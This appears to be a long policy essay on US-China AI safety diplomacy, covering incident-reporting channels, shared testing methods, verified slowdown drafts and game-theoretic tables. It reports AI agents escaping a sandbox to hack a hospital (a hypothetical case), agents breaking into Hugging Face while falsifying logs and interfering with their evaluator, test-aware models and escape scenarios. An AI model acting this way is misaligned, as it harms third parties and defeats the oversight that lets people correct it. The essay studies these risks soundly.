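| Chip controls and the "right to development" | Rivalry, plus American fear of China's armed forces | Yes, though perhaps in a milder form |
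| Distillation | Commercial competition | Yes |
| Cyberattacks and military AI | Rivalry; Chinese secrecy makes it worse | Yes |
| Demand for an equal say in the rules | China's wish for a status that matches its power | Yes |
| Taiwan | A territorial claim, which one-party rule makes harder to settle | Probably |
| Few published safety results | Company habits and weak official pressure | Partly; a more open policy could change it |
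| Priority for "political and ideological security" | One-party rule | No |
| Red line on "path and system" | One-party rule | Mostly not |
| Opposition to AI rules in Washington | American politics | Yes, whoever governs China |
| Knowledge in companies, authority in governments | The way both countries develop AI | Yes |

Only two of the obstacles in the table depend mainly on the Communist Party's hold on power. Neither prevents a narrow agreement on, say, pathogens or nuclear command, because such an agreement need not involve Chinese politics. They would matter more if a limit on AI required foreigners to inspect Chinese institutions.

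The United States has also moved to restrict democracies' access to technology and fought with them over chips. A Biden-era rule, which Washington never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026, would have limited access to advanced AI chips for most of the world, including India and Switzerland. In 1987 the Reagan administration put 100 percent tariffs on some electronics from Japan, a democratic ally, in a dispute over semiconductors. A democratic China with strong AI companies could expect similar treatment.

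Taiwan is the obstacle for which the effect of political change in China is hardest to predict. The government that ruled China before the Communists also claimed the island, and an elected Chinese government might find the claim too popular to drop. But many Taiwanese reject unification because they do not want to live under the Communist Party, so a different system in Beijing could make a peaceful settlement easier.

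The sorting also assumes that the rivalry would continue. Americans do not worry about British nuclear weapons, and part of what they fear about Chinese AI is who would control it. If political change made China more like Britain, several of the "yes" answers would become "no". Japan's example suggests that this effect could be limited. In the 1980s, its alliance with the United States removed the military fear, but the two countries still fought over chips. A country as large as China might also remain a military rival under an elected government, in which case nearly all of these obstacles would remain.

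## The case for limited agreements with the present Chinese government

Most obstacles to an AI agreement come from rivalry, so a new government in Beijing might not remove them, and nobody knows when one would come. AI agents are already breaking into networks. Supporters of limited agreements therefore want the two present governments to warn each other about serious accidents, compare ways of testing models and work together against criminals who misuse AI.

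### Cooperation without trust

A warning about an accident serves the side that gives it, unlike a cap on training. If an American AI agent damages a Chinese power station by mistake, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody ordered it, since Beijing may otherwise retaliate. That would be true whether China was a dictatorship or a democracy. Self-interest also gives each country a reason to care about the other's safety practices. Anyone can download many of the best Chinese models, so a Chinese model that helps a novice make a pathogen endangers Americans too.

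In the Chinese version of this argument, *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends narrow technical cooperation, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". According to Xiao, Western governments tend to believe that rules and transparency can build trust over time, while Chinese diplomats more often want trust to exist before cooperation begins. Requiring trust first would leave the two countries very little to attempt. Xiao favors cooperating anyway because an AI system that escapes control can harm both countries even if they don't trust each other.

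RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of permissive action links to argue that waiting also has a drawback. These are locks that stop anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union. The lack of such contact with China and Pakistan hindered sharing, even though circumstances tended to favor it. Officials who first meet during an AI emergency would have the same problem.

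*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Christina Knight and Scott Singer, Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives an example of Chinese policy improving under the present government. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui caused an international outcry by revealing that he had secretly edited the genes of twin babies. China punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that pass to descendants, and set up a national ethics committee. Gene editing was an easier case than AI because China gave up no military advantage by tightening its rules. Knight and Singer also vouch for those rules only "on paper". Still, the Communist Party brought its rules closer to foreign safety standards without a change of leader.

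### Four subjects for talks

**Misuse by non-state groups.** Xiao would start with the use of cyberattacks and biological weapons by such groups. The same article also suggests compatible watermarks for AI-generated media, so that each country can read the other's labels, and joint work against fraud. Knight and Singer explain why Americans should care about Chinese safeguards. US government researchers found that R1-0528, a 2025 model from DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When researchers used common tricks for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. The figures are old for this field and come from a government that competes with DeepSeek, but the gap is very large.

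A proposal on the website China-US Focus goes further, calling for the two governments to jointly track and neutralize harmful agents released by malicious groups. To do this, they would probably have to share intelligence, which is much harder than comparing watermarks.

Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share their methods for testing AI models for dangers before release, but not their findings. In a wet-lab proxy study, for example, people with different levels of training try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance, some with an AI model's help and some with published literature alone. The governments could discuss laboratory security, the choice of stand-in and the design of the comparison. They would withhold the exact questions that got useful answers from the model, and any biological knowledge that brought a novice close to a weapon. They could also compare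 filters that sit outside a model and block dangerous requests, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

The dividing line is unclear in places. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that a technique which makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is worth giving even to an adversary. That attitude is sensible, but it is hard to use as a rule because there is no agreed way to measure "25 percent safer".

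Matt Sheehan of Carnegie named more specific topics at a Brookings Institution discussion in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). They include how to test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes, or sealed environments, that reliably contain the models run in them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri wants the next talks to consider what developers must do before they release a system. This is closer to a shared rule than to an exchange of tips, so it would require more of both governments.

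The channel that Trump and Xi promised in September is meant for reporting AI incidents. RAND considers this one of the safer subjects for cooperation, because a government can report an accident without explaining how to build the system that caused it.

Xiao suggests that the two sides identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. The lists would have to name categories, such as hospitals or dams, because a list of particular sites and their weaknesses would help an attacker. No outsider could check compliance, and intelligence services would press for exceptions. But if both governments had renounced attacks on hospitals, an intrusion into one would seem slightly more likely to be an accident, and a deliberate attack would be harder to excuse.

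Xiao thinks child safety, jobs and education may be the easiest subjects to agree on. They are useful for showing goodwill but have little to do with preventing a disaster.

### A break-in at a Chinese hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills in a sandbox. Overnight the agent gets out onto the internet and breaks into a poorly protected hospital network in Chengdu. It copies itself onto several servers and overloads them. By morning doctors cannot open their patients' records.

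If an American company's AI agents attacked a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital would probably notice before the company did. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026. OpenAI's August technical report and press accounts indicate that the company identified its own agents as the likely culprits only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies and could telephone each other, but an administrator at the Chengdu hospital would not know whom to call.

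The hospital tells its local authorities, who pass the report to an agency in Beijing. In the United States, the company has to tell the government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, the company's lawyers may prefer to wait until they are sure, leaving Washington with nothing to pass on.

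China may have the more useful experience with incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some kind of it, according to RAND. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants to go further and copy civil aviation's mandatory incident notices, as reported in DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

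Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The agent is American, so Washington has to warn Beijing, but the timing depends on what counts as "serious". Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Under that rule, Washington would call as soon as it learned that the agent was inside the hospital's network. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, in which case Washington might not call until the records system failed.

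The lower threshold could give the hospital hours to protect itself, but it could also produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them. The governments could address this with two levels of alert, a routine notice between technicians for unauthorized access and an urgent call for harm to patients, power supplies or banks. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

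Xiao would begin with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and Triolo thinks the channel would need some dedicated technical staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on testing AI models, could run the American side. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, so a warning to Beijing about a runaway AI agent might come from the same department that issues the chip controls, which is the one Chinese officials resent most.

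Washington then has to decide how much to tell. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the break-in and network addresses involved | Yes | The hospital's engineers can compare them with their own records |
| Whether the company has shut the agent down | Yes | Beijing needs to know if the danger is continuing |
| How to find and remove the agent's copies | Yes | The hospital may not recover without it |
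| The security flaw that the agent used | Enough to close it | Full details could help others attack American hospitals |
| The test that the agent was taking | In outline | It supports the claim of an accident, but the full test could help train a hacking system |
| The model itself and its training methods | No | The hospital does not need them |

The security flaw would probably cause the longest argument in Washington, because an intelligence agency might be using the same one.

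Suppose the Americans make the call and the addresses match the hospital's records. Beijing would then know that an American system broke in, but not whether the break-in was an accident, since a deliberate attacker would have the same information and would also claim innocence. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

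The Americans could make their account more believable afterwards. The company could help repair the hospital's systems, and Washington could disclose the accident publicly, even though this would do it some harm. The claim that limited steps need no trust is therefore slightly too strong. The caller need not trust the other side, but the call is of little use unless the other side believes it.

If Washington takes nine days to warn Beijing about a cyberattack, Chinese investigators may already have traced it to American servers and concluded that a US spy agency was behind it. China might by then have retaliated against an American network, and Washington's explanation would sound like an excuse.

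A hasty warning can also harm patients. If the company misreads its records and says that the agent is spreading to other hospitals, Chinese officials might disconnect dozens of them. It would be worse if a government used the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, because the other side would doubt every later call once it found out. The two sides could reduce the danger of honest mistakes by letting callers label early information as unconfirmed and correct it later, but they have no similar remedy for lies.

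The channel would also need confidentiality. Triolo told VOA that its durability depends on how it protects sensitive information. If Beijing broadcast an American warning on state television, Washington would be slow to send another. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", meaning limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public. Officials could practice using the channel by discussing the Hugging Face attack without revealing anything new.

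By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported.

### What the Geneva talks showed

The Geneva talks of May 2024, the first attempt at limited steps, are the best evidence against them. Knight and Singer say the talks failed because the United States sent technical experts from inside the government, while China sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They want the talks to include experts from outside government who have good official connections, such as researchers at Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. A skeptic could draw the harsher conclusion that Beijing uses safety talks to complain about chips. Britain, which has strong AI testers, could keep the discussion going when relations between Washington and Beijing are bad.

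The American account needs some qualification. According to Geopolitechs, China's science and industry ministries were also in Geneva, though in supporting roles. To Beijing, the chip controls were relevant to the talks because they affect which AI systems China can build at all. The talks may also have achieved more than their lack of a joint statement suggests. Six months later Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear weapons, which Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, so he has a stake in that judgment. There is no public evidence that the Geneva talks led to the agreement.

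The September 2026 talks are a partial test of these explanations. Negotiators left export controls out of the AI discussion, and within a week the two governments had promised to build a channel, so the skeptic's prediction that China would insist on talking about chips was wrong on that occasion. But the result does not fit Knight and Singer's explanation very well either, because treasury and trade officials led the talks, not AI specialists. The leaders' interest in a result probably mattered more than the delegates' expertise. Chan similarly stresses the value of a "green light from the top in China". Before the May summit, Singer (2026) judged 2026 a much better time for AI diplomacy than 2024.

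Expertise will matter more in the next stage, when someone has to define what counts as an incident. The Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next session for November 27, under Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator. By early December, no public report had confirmed that it took place. Knight and Singer wanted the talks protected from changes in the wider relationship, but the governments have assigned them to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The complaint about chips also remains. China Daily's November 12 editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), backed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting technology exports at the same time.

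### Whether talks buy China time or technology

Talks with the United States cannot explain China's recent gains in AI, although critics suspect that China wants to keep Washington talking while it catches up. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The two governments held almost no official AI talks in that period. The talks also did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls in November.

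The charge would have more force if the United States started holding back new restrictions to protect the dialogue. Xiao's advice against imposing them just before a dialogue could lead to that. One postponement would do little harm, but if the two sides met every two months, a meeting would nearly always be coming up, and repeated postponements could become a freeze on new controls.

The worry about technology is better founded, and RAND sets out several ways in which safety work can leak ability:

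- Some safety methods are general-purpose. Training a model on human ratings can make it politer or more helpful, and can equally teach it party ideology.
- A developer can turn a test into training material. A set of exercises that measures hacking skill can also teach it.
- Research into how models work inside has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

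RAND partly accepts the objection that Chinese researchers would make most of these discoveries anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. It therefore prefers to discuss nontechnical subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning levels of ability or dangerous behavior that call for greater concern. Knight and Singer would go further into testing, though they too would keep the contents of the tests secret. Both proposals would exclude the hacking exercises in RAND's example.

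RAND also worries that helping China make its AI more reliable could encourage it to put AI into military systems before it was safe enough. American officials once withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan for a similar reason. They feared that Pakistan, with firmer control over its weapons, would keep them at higher readiness. This objection applies even to nontechnical help, but it implies that Americans should want Chinese AI to stay unreliable, which is hard to defend when its failures can cross borders. RAND still favors careful engagement.

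### What limited steps leave undone

Supporters answer their critics by pointing out how little these agreements demand. Neither country has to stop training a model, give up a chip or admit an inspector. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do within its own system to reduce them.

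Leaders may point to a hotline as proof that they have dealt with the problem, but this matters only if a stronger agreement was available. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. If Chan and Lewis are right, giving up the hotline would not lead to a treaty.

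These steps require little of either government, which is also their main weakness. In the hospital case, Beijing would have learned of the break-in sooner through a perfect channel, but the channel would not have prevented it. The American company could still have run the same test in the same insecure sandbox, and the US government could have allowed it without breaking any promise. Comparing test methods does not oblige anyone to use them or to hold back a model that fails. Neither government would learn from these steps what the other is building in secret.

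These gaps matter most if AI systems start to improve themselves faster than people can follow. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said at a recent forum in Hong Kong that this process had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber. Chinese experts there supported safety cooperation with the United States but rejected the American companies' calls to slow down, and Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came before everything else. Their position is compatible with every step described here, but not with a limit on how powerful the next system may be. A government that thinks such a system could escape control would need the other side to accept that limit before anybody built the system.

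## The case for binding, inspected limits with the present Chinese government

A hotline would not stop either country from building an AI system that nobody can control. Some researchers therefore want the United States and China to limit how capable AI systems may become and to let each other's inspectors check. They think the present governments could agree to this because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both.

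The argument depends only on Xi wanting the Communist Party to stay in power, not on his sharing American values or caring what happens to Americans. A machine that escaped human control could end the party's rule along with every other government's. The party's concern for "political security" makes it a difficult partner in preventing misuse, but it would be a reason to accept limits that guard against loss of control. China would have to let foreigners inspect its data centers, which its present leaders could decide to do.

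### Two draft agreements

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the stricter of two detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

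The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, followed in July 2026 with "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends what the group calls a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. The group's announcement of *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its six authors, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

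MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low enough that China could not repeat the training run for R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had completed by early 2025 using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use existing models.

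Under Plan A, both countries would declare their compute, and the whole world would pause new training runs during the negotiations, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. Companies would then resume training below a ceiling on ability, which both governments would raise together, at the same rate. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies would pause again in the mid-2030s, when systems were about as able as the best human experts, and those systems would then work on alignment. Even with these limits, the authors expect the economy to grow by as much as 100 percent a year. That forecast is very speculative, but a plan expected to bring growth should be easier for Beijing to accept, where a government adviser has said that development comes before everything else.

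Both proposals depend on controlling chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive ones. MIRI's draft would have governments locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, but only about two weeks to reach the level at which monitoring begins. Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint control and move nearly all chips into data centers that the other side can audit. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that checks on data centers appear possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

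Smuggling could undermine such a deal even if the Chinese government were honest. As Kokotajlo points out, Beijing may not know where the chips smuggled into China are, and Washington would not believe Beijing if it admitted this. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

The two drafts take opposite approaches to research. MIRI would ban work that leads toward superintelligence, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, just small enough to escape monitoring, would match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do today. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so governments could check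 on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. But a Chinese scientist probably could not safely tell foreign inspectors about a secret state project.

Plan A would instead have companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, except the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). Outside experts could then spot dangerous practices, and rivals could catch up, so that no company or country gained a monopoly. But publication would also spread any discovery that made superintelligence possible on a few chips. One reader raised this problem in a comment on the group's announcement and wanted penalties for sharing such knowledge. One author replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if there were the political will.

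### Disputes and enforcement

MIRI's proposed coalition would answer to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. A small council can change the rules quickly, but two members have no way to break a tie. The two countries would use their influence, and sanctions where necessary, to bring in all other countries, which Scher and colleagues think is essential. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

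In Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, and the countries that matter for AI would form the Consortium. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026) objects that the plan contains almost no procedure for settling disputes within the Consortium. In one episode of the scenario, a training method is banned if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A Chinese official would want firmer rules than that before exposing his country's economy to an American veto. A Plan A author replied that they would gladly adopt a better structure, and that open research would be an improvement even without one. The critic seems right that governments would want the structure first.

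The need for it is greater because of how Plan A punishes a breach. Each country would be able to destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal began. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The chips might need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Or the United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its new ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance even without a treaty. Plan A would arrange the sabotage in advance, in a form less likely to start a war.

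The critique compares this arrangement with nuclear deterrence and finds it weaker. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but no instrument can show that AI research has become dangerous, and experts would disagree about whether it had. A government might also destroy its rival's data centers for another reason, such as its own economy's lower dependence on AI chips. MIRI's draft has more familiar penalties, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which leaves room for sabotage or force.

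### Agreeing on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes something less demanding in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman thinks the two governments will not agree on values or on a permanent speed limit for AI, but could agree on which catastrophes they want to avoid. They would choose warning signs in advance and commit to slow or pause specified kinds of development when the signs appeared, before any system became dangerous.

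Her possible signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities. An unusual jump in a developer's chip use could also count, as could methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing.

A government that doubts the danger could sign this kind of agreement more easily than MIRI's draft, because it would expect the brakes never to apply. But if a warning sign appeared, the country in the lead would have a strong incentive to dispute it. By Wagman's account, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. That is close to one of her warning signs, so Washington and Beijing might first have to argue over whether American companies should already have braked.

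Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be likely enough to be detected, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

### When holding back pays

Whether complying is better depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. The invented numbers below illustrate the argument. Each country either holds back or races. Leaving aside any danger from AI itself, a country gets 3 points if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Each country loses 20 points if either loses control of AI. The columns show a country's average score if its government thinks the chance of losing control is 0, 5 or 20 percent when either country races.

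| What the countries do | Danger 0% | Danger 5% | Danger 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other holds back | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | −1 | −4 |

At 5 percent, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings a country 4 points instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the other side races. Both therefore race and get 0, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

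At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a country does better by holding back if the other does too, since it gets 3 points rather than 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it can be sure the other will. But holding back while the other side races is still the worst result. With these numbers, the incentive changes at 10 percent, where the expected loss from a catastrophe (10 percent of 20 points) equals the 2 extra points from winning alone.

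A government crosses that line when it comes to believe that people might lose control of what they build. Believing only that superintelligence will be powerful has the opposite effect, because it makes winning more attractive. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive and easy to control therefore has the strongest reason to race. If winning alone were worth 15 points instead of 5, the line would move from 10 percent to 60 percent. Extinction might reasonably count as a loss of much more than 20 points, and at 200 the line would fall to 6 percent, even with winning alone still worth 15.

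Even a worried government needs some confidence that its rival will also hold back. With the table's original numbers, a government that puts the danger at 11 percent should hold back only if it thinks the other side is at least 83 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 50 percent if it puts the danger at 15 percent, and to about a third if it puts the danger at 20 percent. Inspections can provide some of this confidence, and they matter most to governments that are barely worried enough to consider holding back.

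Inspections can also change the choice of a government that is still in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries have signed an agreement, and each will go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. A government that puts the danger at 5 percent gets 3 points for complying, 4 for cheating undetected, and 0 if it is caught and both go back to racing. Cheating is worth 3.6 points on average if the chance of detection is 10 percent, so the government cheats, but only 2.4 if the chance is 40 percent, so the government complies.

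| Government's estimate of the danger | Detection needed to deter cheating | With an extra 2-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 50% | Above 33% |
| 5% | Above 25% | Above 17% |
| More than 10% | None, if it is confident that the other side complies | None, on the same condition |

The penalty could be sanctions or the loss of data centers. It can partly make up for weak inspections, which is why Wagman asks for both detection and penalties. Repeated inspections also help. If each had a 10 percent chance of finding a secret project, three would have a 27 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 52 percent chance. This holds only if the chances are independent, but inspectors could miss a well-hidden site every time for the same reason.

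Inspectors also have to detect cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. *Plan A* calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain one, which would leave inspectors years to find it. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports that substantial uncertainty remains about such projects. If a secret project needed only a year, the same inspections would deter far less.

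A government might also hold back regardless of what its rival does. With these numbers, it would have to put the danger of racing alone above 10 percent and think that joining a race its rival had already started would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. This would matter if both governments learned how to build superintelligence in a small secret facility, where neither could detect the other's work. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that each government would then have to decide on its own not to build it, which requires a much stronger belief in the danger than signing the original deal does.

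### Why neither government has agreed

Beijing has rejected calls to slow down, and Washington has not committed to doing so. Both are acting as if they think the danger is small or do not expect the other side to hold back. Their public statements do not show which, and better inspections would help only with the second problem.

Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese leaders probably do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal if incidents like the Hugging Face attack change their minds, or if they conclude that the American lead in compute will keep them behind. Alexander adds that an "enforced tie" would suit the country that is losing. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that China will see itself as losing. China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and may not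 regard a lag of about eight months in AI as a threat to its survival. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken the case for China to sign, but said that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if it were losing its lead.

The United States would give up more than China. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would give up the American technological lead. Under Plan A, the United States would publish its methods and so lose its lead in algorithms, but it would secure a lasting advantage in compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the terms until both sides accept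 them, but this works only if such terms exist.

The payoff table shows why the two governments may not agree to limits. Suppose Washington expects to win a race in which both countries take part, and values that race at 4 points instead of 1, before subtracting for danger. It would then prefer the race to mutual restraint unless it put the danger above 5 percent. Below that, it would turn down the agreement even if inspectors could catch every cheat, because verification would not change its estimate of the danger.

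Kokotajlo offers such a government other reasons to sign. He argues that a president or chief executive with sole command of superintelligence could end American democracy, and that rivals who feared domination might start a war. Critics of MIRI's draft worry that tracking chips and researchers would give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. This argument could persuade an American who doubts that AI will escape control, but it is less likely to persuade a leader who expects to be one of those people.

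Both groups of authors admit that the political will does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stronger limits as concern grows. They oppose waiting for proof of danger because by then chips will have spread further and a dangerous model might already exist, so governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

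Kokotajlo points out that governments can change course quickly. He says the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. In the 100 or so war games that his group has run, players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut AI down, usually after a system had escaped. The players had nothing at stake, so this is weak evidence about real leaders. The timing is also a problem for the plan, because it suggests that governments might not agree until after the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent.

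An agreement could also collapse after a few years. Under Plan A the world would keep building data centers during the slowdown, so a new race would start with far more compute and move much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to someone who thinks the present race is almost certain to end in extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects limits on compute to prevent a runaway acceleration, a failed agreement could be considerably worse than none. The paper proposes destroying the new data centers if the deal breaks down, which again raises doubts about whether either government would agree. MIRI's longer halt would have to survive many more changes of government in Washington.

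Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, which he thinks now take up perhaps half. He guesses roughly that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and he expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. This could still be consistent with MIRI's estimate that an American pause would gain only six months, because copying helps a follower catch up with the leader much more than it helps the follower overtake it.

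## The case for widening the American lead before negotiating

A country that expects to catch up with its rival has little reason to accept a limit that would prevent it. Some American analysts therefore want the United States to widen its lead in AI until China gives up hope of catching up. A limit that also slowed the United States would then appeal to China, because it would hold back a rival that China could not match.

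The strategy depends on a change in Beijing's calculations, which the Communist Party could make under Xi Jinping and without a new political system.

### McGuire's argument

Chris McGuire makes the fullest case for this approach in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article he wrote ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. Before that, he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

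He thinks Beijing's aim in safety talks is to get American technology. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He adds that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Officials who share that view would suspect that any limit on AI was a trap.

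McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States, close enough for Beijing to believe it can catch up. As long as Beijing believes this and does not fear punishment for cheating, he expects it to refuse serious limits, or to sign them and break them. He estimates that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Washington would have to stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through third countries and making their own with American tools.

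If the United States widened its lead, China would fear what American AI could do to it. McGuire expects China would then welcome talks that put even modest constraints on American systems, and would have little leverage over the terms. China would also keep its promises, because it would expect the better American models to expose cheating and Washington to retaliate.

He considers two other ways of changing Beijing's mind and rejects both:

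- Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it then kept an agreement. McGuire objects that this gambles American security on China's goodwill.
- Washington could keep its present policy and wait for an AI crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened the nuclear powers. That gambles on a disaster.

McGuire would accept talks with China alongside this pressure if they were limited to safety and left out export controls. Washington has since done part of this. Negotiators kept the controls out of the September talks, and in November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers. But the Trump administration still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and McGuire's plan would end those sales.

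The three options omit a fourth, in which Washington eases some controls in exchange for limits that inspectors can check. McGuire dismisses any agreement now as impossible to verify, but his plan relies on American AI to detect Chinese violations later. He does not explain how a better model would find a hidden data center.

### A lead to spend on safety

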